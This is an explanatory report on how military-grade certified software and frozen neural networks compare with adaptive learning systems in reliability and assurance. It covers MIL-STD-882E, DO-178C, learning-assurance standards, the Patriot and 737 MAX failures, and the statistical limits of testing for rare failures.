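# Military-Grade Verified AI and Adaptive Learning Systems: How Their Reliability Compares

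## What "military-grade verified AI" means and what it is compared with

"Military-grade verified AI" is an informal name for artificial intelligence built to strict standards for weapons, aircraft and other machines whose failure can kill. Before anyone relies on such a system, engineers fix its behaviour and check it, and an authority approves it. The usual alternative is an adaptive learning system, which keeps changing its behaviour during use and which people trust mainly because it performs well.

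Autopilots can be conventional or adaptive. A conventional autopilot moves the control surfaces by rules its designers set before flight. If a missile fragment tears away part of the tail, those rules stay the same, although the aircraft now responds differently to the controls. An adaptive flight controller measures the difference between how the aircraft moves and how it should move, and adjusts its own rules to close the gap. NASA has flown such controllers on a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B. An air force can find out in advance what a conventional autopilot will do after tail damage, even if that is the wrong response. An adaptive controller may have a better chance of bringing the aircraft home, but nobody can inspect before take-off the exact rules it will be using after the damage.

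*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback when the system or its surroundings change. Such systems are difficult to verify, according to the report, because safety requirements assume that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation, which is harder to do for a system that learns in flight. The report does not conclude that adaptive systems are unusable. Industrial plants and guided missiles already relied on adaptive control in 2016, though civil aviation did not.

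### What "mil-spec" means

The phrase "mil-spec" comes from procurement. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Standardization Program (DSP) Procedures* (2014) defines a defense specification, commonly called a MIL-SPEC, as a document setting out the essential technical requirements for military-only or heavily modified commercial products. A defense standard, or MIL-STD, sets uniform requirements for manufacturing processes, test methods, interface designs and other practices.

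IEEE's overview *Military standards* gives two well-known examples. Under MIL-STD-810, testers expose equipment to temperature cycles, vibration, shock, humidity and altitude. MIL-STD-461 covers electromagnetic interference. A laptop could pass both whatever software it runs, so neither result shows whether an AI model makes good decisions. MIL-STD-882E, on system safety, and DO-178C, a civil standard for airborne software, are more relevant to that question, but neither is a certification label for AI products.

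In its strict sense, the phrase implies that a product has passed tests against a written specification, which states the required results and the criteria for checking them. Examiners test the product before any purchase and independently of it, and if it passes, they add it to a qualified products list. The Department of Defense calls this process qualification, and it suits parts that many programmes buy in the same form. It seldom suits complete weapons, because their specifications are generally unique to one programme. The department also tells buyers to tailor standard requirements to each purchase, so even for ordinary hardware, "mil-spec" does not name one level of quality.

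There appears to be no single public specification that an AI product could meet to qualify as "military-grade". The nearest US document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Some of its procedures are demanding. For example, testers must hold back an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The manual covers how to run tests, but each programme sets its own performance requirements. It also does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

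Sean Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the armed services have no joint standard for the form of the safety argument, the acceptable risk or which test methods are valid. He gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Courtney's views are his own, not the Navy's, though his account fits the manual's limited purpose.

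Congress has begun to fill part of the gap. The defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 requires a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI that the Pentagon acquires, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Security doesn't ensure correct behaviour, since a model protected from tampering may still mistake a bus for a tank. The law also calls for a department-wide assessment framework that would include performance standards and testing procedures, which Courtney says is due in June 2027.

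Military use is weak evidence too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, looked at public information on four commercial models in new Pentagon projects. She argues in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that they would probably miss the usual defence thresholds for critical military-supporting uses. This is an expert's judgement, not a test result, but it distinguishes buying a model from verifying it. "Mil-spec AI" is best understood as loose shorthand for a disciplined way of working, and a buyer should ask the seller which document, which tests and whose approval it refers to.

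### Verification, validation and the related terms

A small surveillance drone might have a function that holds its altitude. The **specification** is the precise statement of what this function must and must not do. For example, in winds of up to 30 knots, it must keep the drone within 50 feet of the commanded altitude and never pitch the nose more than 15 degrees. The wind limit is part of the operating conditions, the defined range of environments and inputs for which an authority approves a system.

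**Verification** means checking that the system meets its written requirements. Engineers fly the drone in a 28-knot wind and read the altitude record. If the largest error is 43 feet, the drone has met the altitude requirement on that flight. (Arms-control negotiators use the same word for confirming that a state keeps to a treaty, the sense in Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.)

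**Validation** checks whether the requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real task. Suppose the navy wants the drone to fly 40 feet above the sea, but the requirement allows an altitude error of 50 feet. The drone could pass every verification test and still fly into the water, because the requirement is wrong.

**Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a precisely stated property. Write h(t) for the drone's altitude at time t and c for the commanded altitude. The property is that

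|h(t) − c| ≤ 50 feet for every t ≥ 0,

for every possible pattern of wind that stays at or below 30 knots, provided the drone starts level at c. There are infinitely many such patterns, and no flight programme could try them all, whereas a proof covers every one. What it covers, however, is a set of equations. If the real motors respond more slowly than the motors in the model, the proof is still correct and the drone can still break the limit.

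**Certification** is an authority's formal decision, based on stated evidence, that a system may be used for a stated purpose. The authority might study the flight records and the proof and approve the drone for patrols over open water, but that approval would not cover flights over a town.

**Assurance** is justified confidence in the system, together with the evidence and argument that justify it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly defines safety assurance as all the activities and records that sufficiently justify the claim that the risks are acceptable. Engineers often write the argument down as an assurance case, which lets a reader who doubts the claim see which piece of evidence to challenge. The drone's case would start with the claim that altitude errors stay within 50 feet. It would support that claim with the proof, measurements showing that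 the real motors are as fast as the proof assumes, and flight tests near the wind limit.

Pullum points out in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that none of these definitions changes when the system contains AI. The work gets harder, though. The most common kind of learned component is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training fits to example data. An altimeter can show whether the drone was at the right height. But when a neural network labels vehicles in camera images, nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a tank, so the specification has to rely on labelled examples. Pullum cites a survey in which engineers named the lack of a clear criterion for the right output among the main obstacles to engineering machine-learning systems.

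A related obstacle, according to the FAA, is that conventional aviation assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design, whereas the developers of a trained network did not choose its parameters one by one. The agency concludes that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. Similarly, the Pentagon's testing office calls the necessary methods and tools "still emerging" on its page about the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

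### Strength of evidence and change after approval

People who speak of "verified AI" tend to mean both that strong evidence supports the system and that the system no longer changes, but a system can have one of these properties without the other.

Evidence ranges from a laboratory demonstration to tests independent of the developer to certification. Systems also differ in how they change after approval. A frozen model is a learned component whose parameters stay fixed once the authority has approved it. With retraining, engineers change the component outside operations and release it as a new version, so each version is frozen while in use. An adaptive system changes itself during use.

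The FAA calls frozen systems "learned AI" and adaptive ones "learning AI". It considers the key safety distinction to be whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control or adapts in the operational environment. Developers can carry out the safety assurance of learned AI during design and validation, according to the agency's text as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics, includes the agency's warning that a learning AI system "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance". The evidence used to approve such a system may therefore no longer apply after it adapts.

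The table sets the two ranges against each other. The vehicle detectors in its middle row are invented.

| | Experimental evidence | Accepted by an authority for a stated use |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen** | A neural network with fixed parameters that its developers have tried only in simulation | The conventional autopilot of an airliner in service |
| **Retrained** | A vehicle detector that its makers refit to new footage each month and send straight to the field | The same detector, if the authority tests and accepts each version before release |
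| **Adaptive** | Research flight controls that relearn a damaged aircraft | None in civil aviation as of 2016; adaptive missile guidance is the nearest case in use |

The phrase "verified AI" tends to obscure the frozen, experimental cell. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) applies the FAA's distinction to military purchasing and describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic. Deterministic means that the same input always gives the same output. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, notes in its glossary of AI certification that a frozen network on suitable hardware can be deterministic. But a deterministic network can still be wrong. If it mistakes a bus for a tank in one image, it will make the same mistake every time it receives that image.

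Engineers also cannot test every possible input. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 24,082 zeros. A million test images cover almost none of them. Most of these versions are meaningless noise, so the count exaggerates the practical problem, but the gaps between tests are real. Pullum describes networks whose behaviour changes radically after a slight change in the input, so a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on an almost identical one. The Department of Defense warns its testers that AI models often depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

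Freezing a model is still valuable because it ensures that the network engineers test is the same one that flies. Early certification work in aviation therefore concentrates on frozen models. The Air Current reports that the first version of ARP6983, a draft industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples. Learning during development does not in itself prevent a system from being accepted. The FAA points to the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance, in which risk models developed through machine learning replaced an older design based on scenarios.

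### Reliability, assurance and flexibility

Reliability is how often a system does what it should under stated conditions. Engineers usually express it as a number, such as one failure per 100,000 flight hours. Assurance is how well anyone can justify that number. Flexibility is how well the system works when conditions change.

A system can be reliable without anyone being able to show it. Suppose one altitude-hold unit fails on average once in 100,000 hours and another once in 1,000 hours, and each flies for 100 hours. If the failure rates are constant, the better unit has about a 99.9% chance of no failures and the worse one about a 90% chance. Both will probably finish without a failure, so 100 hours of flight barely help to tell them apart, even though one is a hundred times more reliable. Conversely, an operator who has logged thousands of failures may know a mediocre machine's reliability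 very precisely.

Flexibility is different from robustness and resilience, and a fixed system can have plenty of both. Pullum defines robustness as maintaining performance despite errors and faulty inputs, and resilience as recovering quickly after an incident. A conventional autopilot may ignore a noisy sensor and restart cleanly after a power cut, but neither ability helps much if the aircraft loses half its tail and the autopilot's rules no longer fit it.

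This is also why "which is more reliable?" has no answer until someone names the conditions. Let p be the share of flying hours that fall outside the conditions the designers planned for, a the hourly failure rate inside those conditions and b the rate outside them. The overall failure rate is

F = (1 − p)a + pb.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the fixed autopilot fails once in a million hours inside its planned conditions and once in 10 hours outside them. The adaptive one fails once in 100,000 hours inside, because learning adds ways to go wrong, and once in 1,000 hours outside. The two are equally reliable when p, the share of hours spent in unplanned conditions, is about 0.00009, or one hour in 11,000. If unplanned conditions are rarer than that, the fixed autopilot is more reliable overall. If they are more common, as they might be in combat, the adaptive one is.

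The answer depends heavily on p and on both values of b, which are the numbers engineers know least well. For the fixed autopilot, they can at least simulate a damaged aircraft and observe what the unchanging rules do. For the adaptive controller, b depends on both the damage and everything the controller has learned before the damage occurs.

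## How a fixed system is certified

Certification of a fixed system starts with the harm its failure could cause. The worse the harm, the more evidence engineers must produce before an authority approves it. One function certified this way is a weapon-release inhibit, software in a strike aircraft that blocks the pilot's release command when dropping a bomb would endanger the crew or people nearby. A simplified version blocks release if the aircraft is on the ground, or if the fuze is set and the aircraft is too low to escape the blast. The pilot can still jettison the bomb at low height if the fuze is safe.

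### From hazard to required work

The main safety standard for US military programmes is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers list the hazards and rate each one by severity. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, or cost at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost from $1 million up to $10 million. It is Marginal if it could cause lost working days or cost from $100,000 up to $1 million. Anything less severe is Negligible.

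Engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is, rating it Frequent, Probable, Occasional, Remote or Improbable. Improbable generally means less than one in a million. Severity and probability together determine the risk level. A Catastrophic hazard is a High risk if it is Occasional or more likely, Serious if it is Remote, and still Medium if it is Improbable. It stops having one of these risk levels only if engineers eliminate it, and training and warnings do not count as elimination.

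When engineers cannot eliminate a hazard, they try remedies in a fixed order: change the design, add a protective device such as the inhibit, add a warning, and only then rely on signs, procedures and training. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone.

Software does not fit the probability scale. A hydraulic pump wears out, so records of similar pumps give a failure rate. Code doesn't wear out, but fails when it meets a situation that its authors handled wrongly, and it will usually fail again whenever that situation recurs. The Department of Defense therefore rules out historical data as a basis for a software function's failure probability. Engineers instead ask how much control the software has and whether anything could stop it in time. The answer, combined with severity, gives a criticality index from 1 to 5:

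| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Autonomous:** nothing else can step in reliably | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **2. Semi-autonomous:** an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **3. Redundant fault-tolerant:** someone or something else must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
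| **4. Influential:** the software informs an operator's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **5. No safety impact** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the depth of analysis and testing. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety-specific analysis or testing.

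If the inhibit's output goes straight to the release circuit, the inhibit belongs in category 1 and gets index 1. Adding one independent safeguard, such as a landing-gear switch that cuts power to the bomb rack, might move it to category 2, but the index for a Catastrophic hazard would still be 1.

A programme may leave the index 1 work incomplete, but it must then record a High risk. Its manager must decide whether to pay for the work or ask a more senior official to accept the risk.

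MIL-STD-882E is still in force. GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 of 27 September 2023 as the current version. The Department of the Air Force safety instruction *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), issued that May, still cites 882E. Work on a successor, 882F, had begun by 2024, but 882F does not appear to have replaced 882E.

### How DO-178C ties code to requirements

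MIL-STD-882E gives engineers a list of analyses but little detail on how to build the software. In civil aviation, and in many military programmes too, the detail comes from DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way to comply with its rules, and an applicant may propose another. Engineers first decide what the worst result of a software failure would be, and that result sets the software level:

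| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives to meet | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| **B** | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | Statement and decision |
| **C** | Major: much higher workload, possible injuries | 62 | Statement |
| **D** | Minor: slightly reduced safety margins | 26 | None |
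| **E** | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Most of the objectives concern the chain from requirement to code to test. A system requirement might be that the aircraft must not release an armed bomb below a safe height. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement for the function that blocks the release, then into low-level requirements precise enough to code from, and then into code. Every requirement also needs tests with expected results.

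Engineers must be able to follow the chain in both directions. A reviewer who starts from the requirements can find any that nobody implemented or tested, and one who starts from the code can find code that no requirement calls for. For example, a programmer might add a shortcut that lets a test laptop switch off the inhibit, then forget to remove it. Every test of the inhibit might still pass, but the reviewer would question the shortcut because it traces to no requirement.

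Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Engineers write their tests from the requirements and only then check coverage. A gap means a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose.

Coverage has three levels. Statement coverage means the tests have executed every line. Decision coverage means every decision has come out both true and false. The strictest level, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires the tests to show that each condition can change a decision's outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

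The inhibit's decision has three conditions:

block = on the ground OR (too low AND fuze set).

Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | On the ground | Too low | Fuze set | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Block |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Release |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Release |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Block |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height and give different results, so height affects the result independently. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the fuze, and tests 3 and 4 show it for being on the ground.

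Suppose the programmer typed OR where the rule has AND, so that the software blocks every release with the fuze set. Decision coverage needs only one case that blocks and one that releases. Test 4 and a flight at safe height with the fuze safe would satisfy this, and both would pass despite the mistake. Test 2 catches it, because the faulty code blocks a release it should allow.

With n independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2^n. For 20 conditions, that is at least 21 tests instead of 1,048,576. However, some faults will show up only in untested combinations.

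DO-178C attaches no failure rate to any of its levels. A Level A approval means that the developers followed a demanding process and that the code matches its requirements. Nobody has to measure that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and testing could hardly establish that anyway. Coverage also can't reveal a missing requirement. If nobody thought to block a release while another aircraft is flying underneath, the inhibit will pass all four tests and still allow the release.

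### Why these steps fail on a neural network

Suppose the air force wants the inhibit to block any release that would hit bystanders. Engineers add a camera and a neural network to detect people within 100 metres of the aim point. The system requirement is still easy to write, but engineers can no longer trace it through to the finished network.

The network might have five million weights. A reviewer cannot trace any one of them, say −0.0831, to a specific requirement, because it contributes slightly to the response to almost every image, and only in combination with the others. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, states that the machine develops the low-level design and that nobody can trace that design directly to functional needs. In SAE International's earlier *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical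 Systems*, the two bodies' joint committee reviewed the existing standards to find why developers could not reliably use them for AI.

Structural coverage fails for a different reason. A typical artificial neuron computes

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x values are its inputs, the w values are its weights and b is a constant. The code for a whole network is largely a loop that repeats this sum with different numbers. One photograph can execute every line. The only decision is whether the sum is above zero, which has a single condition, so a single image will almost certainly satisfy MC/DC as well.

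An engineer could then replace all five million weights with random numbers. The network would no longer recognise anybody, but the coverage report would look the same. The behaviour of ordinary software is in the branches of its code, but a network's behaviour is nearly all in its weights, which structural coverage does not examine. DO-178C is still useful for checking that the loop does its arithmetic correctly, but this is not evidence that the network recognises people.

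In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed a better measure called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that tests designed to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects and used less natural images. Their result does not rule out other measures, but none has gained the standing that MC/DC has for ordinary code.

MIL-STD-882E has the same difficulty. Its control categories work well for a neural network, because they depend on what the software controls, not on how it was made. A network that can block or permit a bomb release will probably get index 1. The programme must then analyse the network's design and code, but will learn little from this about which people the network fails to detect.

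The US National Academies' 2025 report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, attributes part of the problem to a gap between two professions. Machine-learning researchers have mostly worked to improve average performance on test data, while safety engineers worry about the rare case that kills someone. A network that finds 99.5% of people in test images might impress the researchers, but a safety engineer would want to know whether the people it missed have something in common, such as wearing camouflage.

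### The replacement process for learned components

The most developed alternative is the W-shaped learning process, which EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, uses as its framework for assuring machine learning. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. The W adds a second V for the data and the training. For the bystander network, the steps would be roughly these:

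1. Engineers write requirements for the network and define its operating conditions, such as daylight, heights between 2,000 and 10,000 feet, and desert or farmland.
2. They collect and label images that cover those conditions, and set some aside for testing.
3. They choose the type of network and the training method, and record why.
4. They train the network and check how well it does on images it has not seen.
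5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which often means storing the weights less precisely.
6. They test the converted version, because the rounding may have changed some of its answers.
7. Independent reviewers check the data and the training, and the team tests the finished component against the requirements from step 1.

The reviewer still gets no answer about a single weight, but can now ask whether the training images included people lying down, who labelled the images, and how often the network missed such people. EASA (2026) explains this change in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, arguing that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning that produced it. Developers therefore have to justify the data much as they would otherwise justify a design.

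The operating conditions matter much more than they do for conventional software, because test results are little evidence of how the system will behave outside them. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers must also find the situations in which a model's confidence drops and show that these do not create unacceptable risks. Defining the conditions in enough detail is itself a research problem. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers one method, applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and obtains a more detailed description of the conditions than others had produced for the same use.

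The W-shaped process leaves a weaker conclusion than DO-178C does. If the original inhibit fails a test, somebody must fix or explain the defect, but a missed person in a test image may be an error that the requirement allows. SAE International and EUROCAE openly equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted rate of error. Whether the measured rate holds in service depends on how closely the test images resemble what the aircraft will meet.

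Those two bodies are writing the standard, numbered both SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324, that would make such a process an accepted route to approval. The first version covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, and it stops at Level C, so developers may not use it if the safety assessment shows that a failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee set the Level C limit because the technology is new. The bystander network would therefore fall outside the standard unless the designers arranged the rest of the system, for example by adding an independent monitor, so that the network's failure could not by itself cause a death.

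The August 2025 presentation set a publication target of June 2026. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026. ED-324 appears to have missed the June target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (June 2026) lists it as still under development, and EUROCAE's undated working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

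European regulation is also unfinished. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them under human oversight. A proposed third issue, released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). These papers are guidance, and the binding rules would come from a proposal of November 2025. That proposal leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments on it closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had still not published its responses in September and that a second proposal must adapt the general rules to each area of aviation.

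The FAA has published less detail. Its roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where it can, so the delay to ARP6983 matters in the United States. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still finds it uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence. For now, a company that wants approval for a learned component has to negotiate much of the evidence with the regulator case by case. Military buyers are borrowing from the same work. For example, the European Defence Agency (2025) includes a W-shaped lifecycle in its white paper on AI for defence.

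### How military approval differs from civil approval

An airliner's manufacturer needs a certificate from a regulator that neither builds nor flies the aircraft. The regulator applies published minimum standards. For large airliners, a catastrophic system failure must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one per billion flight hours. A manufacturer can propose a different way to reach the same level of safety, but it can't justify a lower level by arguing that the airline needs the aircraft urgently.

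Each US armed service approves its own aircraft, which do not need FAA certificates. The service usually takes its criteria from a Department of Defense handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, and engineers adapt them to the aircraft. Many civil requirements would not suit a fighter, which has ejection seats, live weapons and fuel tanks that may come under fire. The service can approve limited flights early, perhaps only at low speed and over a test range, and relax the limits as evidence accumulates.

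The larger difference is that an armed service may knowingly accept a risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, a Catastrophic hazard that is likely to occur sometime in the life of an aircraft is a High risk, but the aircraft can still fly if the designated official accepts that risk in writing. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users must formally agree first. Accepting such a risk is reasonable in war, when grounding an aircraft may lead to more deaths than flying it. A buyer who hears that a system has military approval should therefore ask which risks officials accepted.

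It also means that the same organisation operates the aircraft and judges whether it is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was already safe. In response, Britain created the Military Aviation Authority to separate regulation from operations.

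### Approved systems that failed

The process described so far does not guarantee that the requirements are right. In the Patriot friendly-fire losses of 2003 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software largely did what its designers had specified, and people died because the specifications were based on mistaken assumptions.

Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can engage them with little human input. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado, partly from its flight path, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because Patriot's designers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles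 in use around the world, and the Tornado met these criteria as it descended to land. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Other safeguards also failed. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery was operating alone, without the communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had emphasised fast reactions and trust in the system. The person who approved the shot had little time or independent information to challenge the system, even though the human approval step might suggest one of the milder software control categories.

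On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles but criticised its poor identification of friendly aircraft and its heavily automated operation. The board also noted that, with about 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 Patriot units, friendly aircraft may have crossed a Patriot radar's view millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur.

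MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots corrected it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. MCAS also activated on a false reading before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

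In its final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the single-sensor design of MCAS to Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it promptly. On that assumption, the failure was not especially dangerous and one sensor was enough. The committee found that the assumption was wrong, although it was consistent with industry guidance and the design met all the certification requirements.

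The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the error had survived testing because Boeing had not simulated a faulty sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and had checked this rating with pilots in a simulator only by moving the tail as MCAS would. A faulty sensor would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots of flight 610 had to deal with several problems at once instead of the single one tested. The main safeguard was a correct reaction by the pilots, but MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures and training last among the remedies for a hazard.

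Both cases weaken the claim that being fixed and approved makes a system safe. Better coverage or more careful coding would not have prevented either one. But a system that learns from experience would not obviously have done better. MCAS received a false sensor reading, and an adaptive controller that trusted the same sensor could have learned the wrong response from it.

A better defense of conventional certification is that when a certified system fails, investigators can find the cause and engineers can correct it. The British board could name the classification criteria and recommend how to narrow them. In the MCAS case, the records included the hazard rating, the assumption behind it and the simulator tests meant to support it. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Each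 change addresses a specific finding. The FAA reviewed the changes and allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The same correction could go to every aircraft in the fleet.

A frozen neural network offers some of this. Investigators could replay the images from an accident and get the same wrong answer, and they might find that the training data contained nothing similar. They would find it harder to show that this gap caused the error, or that training on more images had fixed it without creating others. With an adaptive system, they would first have to reconstruct what it had learned by the time of the accident.

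The reply is strongest for repeat accidents, but it doesn't help the victims of the first. Preventing a repeat also depends on somebody acting. Within weeks of the Lion Air crash, investigators knew that MCAS had responded to a bad sensor. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a correction. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash came three months later.

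## What testing can show about rare failures

DO-178C leaves out failure rates because the methods for estimating software error rates did not give trustworthy results at the required level. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes an earlier version of the standard that states this limitation. The arithmetic behind it applies to both conventional software and neural networks, and it gives engineers a strong reason to freeze a system before they test it.

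### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a flight controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours without failing is

e^(−λT).

After T hours without a failure, engineers want to rule out high values of λ. By convention, they rule out any rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 and solving for T gives

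T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

To show with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour), engineers need about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. Ten test aircraft flying 60 hours a week each would take 50 weeks. The usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would require about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still take 342 years. A single failure during the test raises the required hours from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ.

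Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even a system at the 10⁻⁹ limit has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many such systems.

The bound is useful for less demanding targets. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He adds that where they can, merely following a standard may lead them to miss chances to reduce risk.

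The bound depends on three assumptions. The trials must be independent. If the bystander network from the previous section processes 30,000 video frames from one flight, the same few people appear thousands of times, so the frames are much weaker evidence than 30,000 separate scenes. The test conditions must also represent the conditions of use, so flights without failures over desert are little evidence of reliability over snow. Finally, the system must stay the same, because test hours count only towards the version tested.

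### Why changing the system resets the count

A fleet that flies 2,000 hours a week collects evidence at this pace:

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1.5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 15 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 150 weeks |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | About 29,000 years |

If engineers freeze the controller, they can support a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour after nearly three years. If they change it every week, each version accumulates only 2,000 hours. A week without failures rules out only rates above 3/2,000, or one failure in about 670 hours, which is 150 times the rate they want to claim. Even if the fleet flew for 20 years without an accident, no single version would have more than 2,000 hours of failure-free operation.

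The count is even smaller for an adaptive controller. If each of 50 aircraft has a controller that learns from its own flights, after a week there are 50 different controllers with 40 hours each.

Because an adaptive controller's learning rule never changes, engineers can reasonably treat the rule and everything it learns as one fixed system. But that system does not have a constant failure rate, because it behaves differently after 500 hours of learning than after five. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a failure rate that varies with time requires even more testing than a constant one. Testers would have to put the system into the state it might have reached at each point of interest and test it there. For an adaptive controller, that means reproducing many possible learning histories.

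### The classic arguments against testing alone

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

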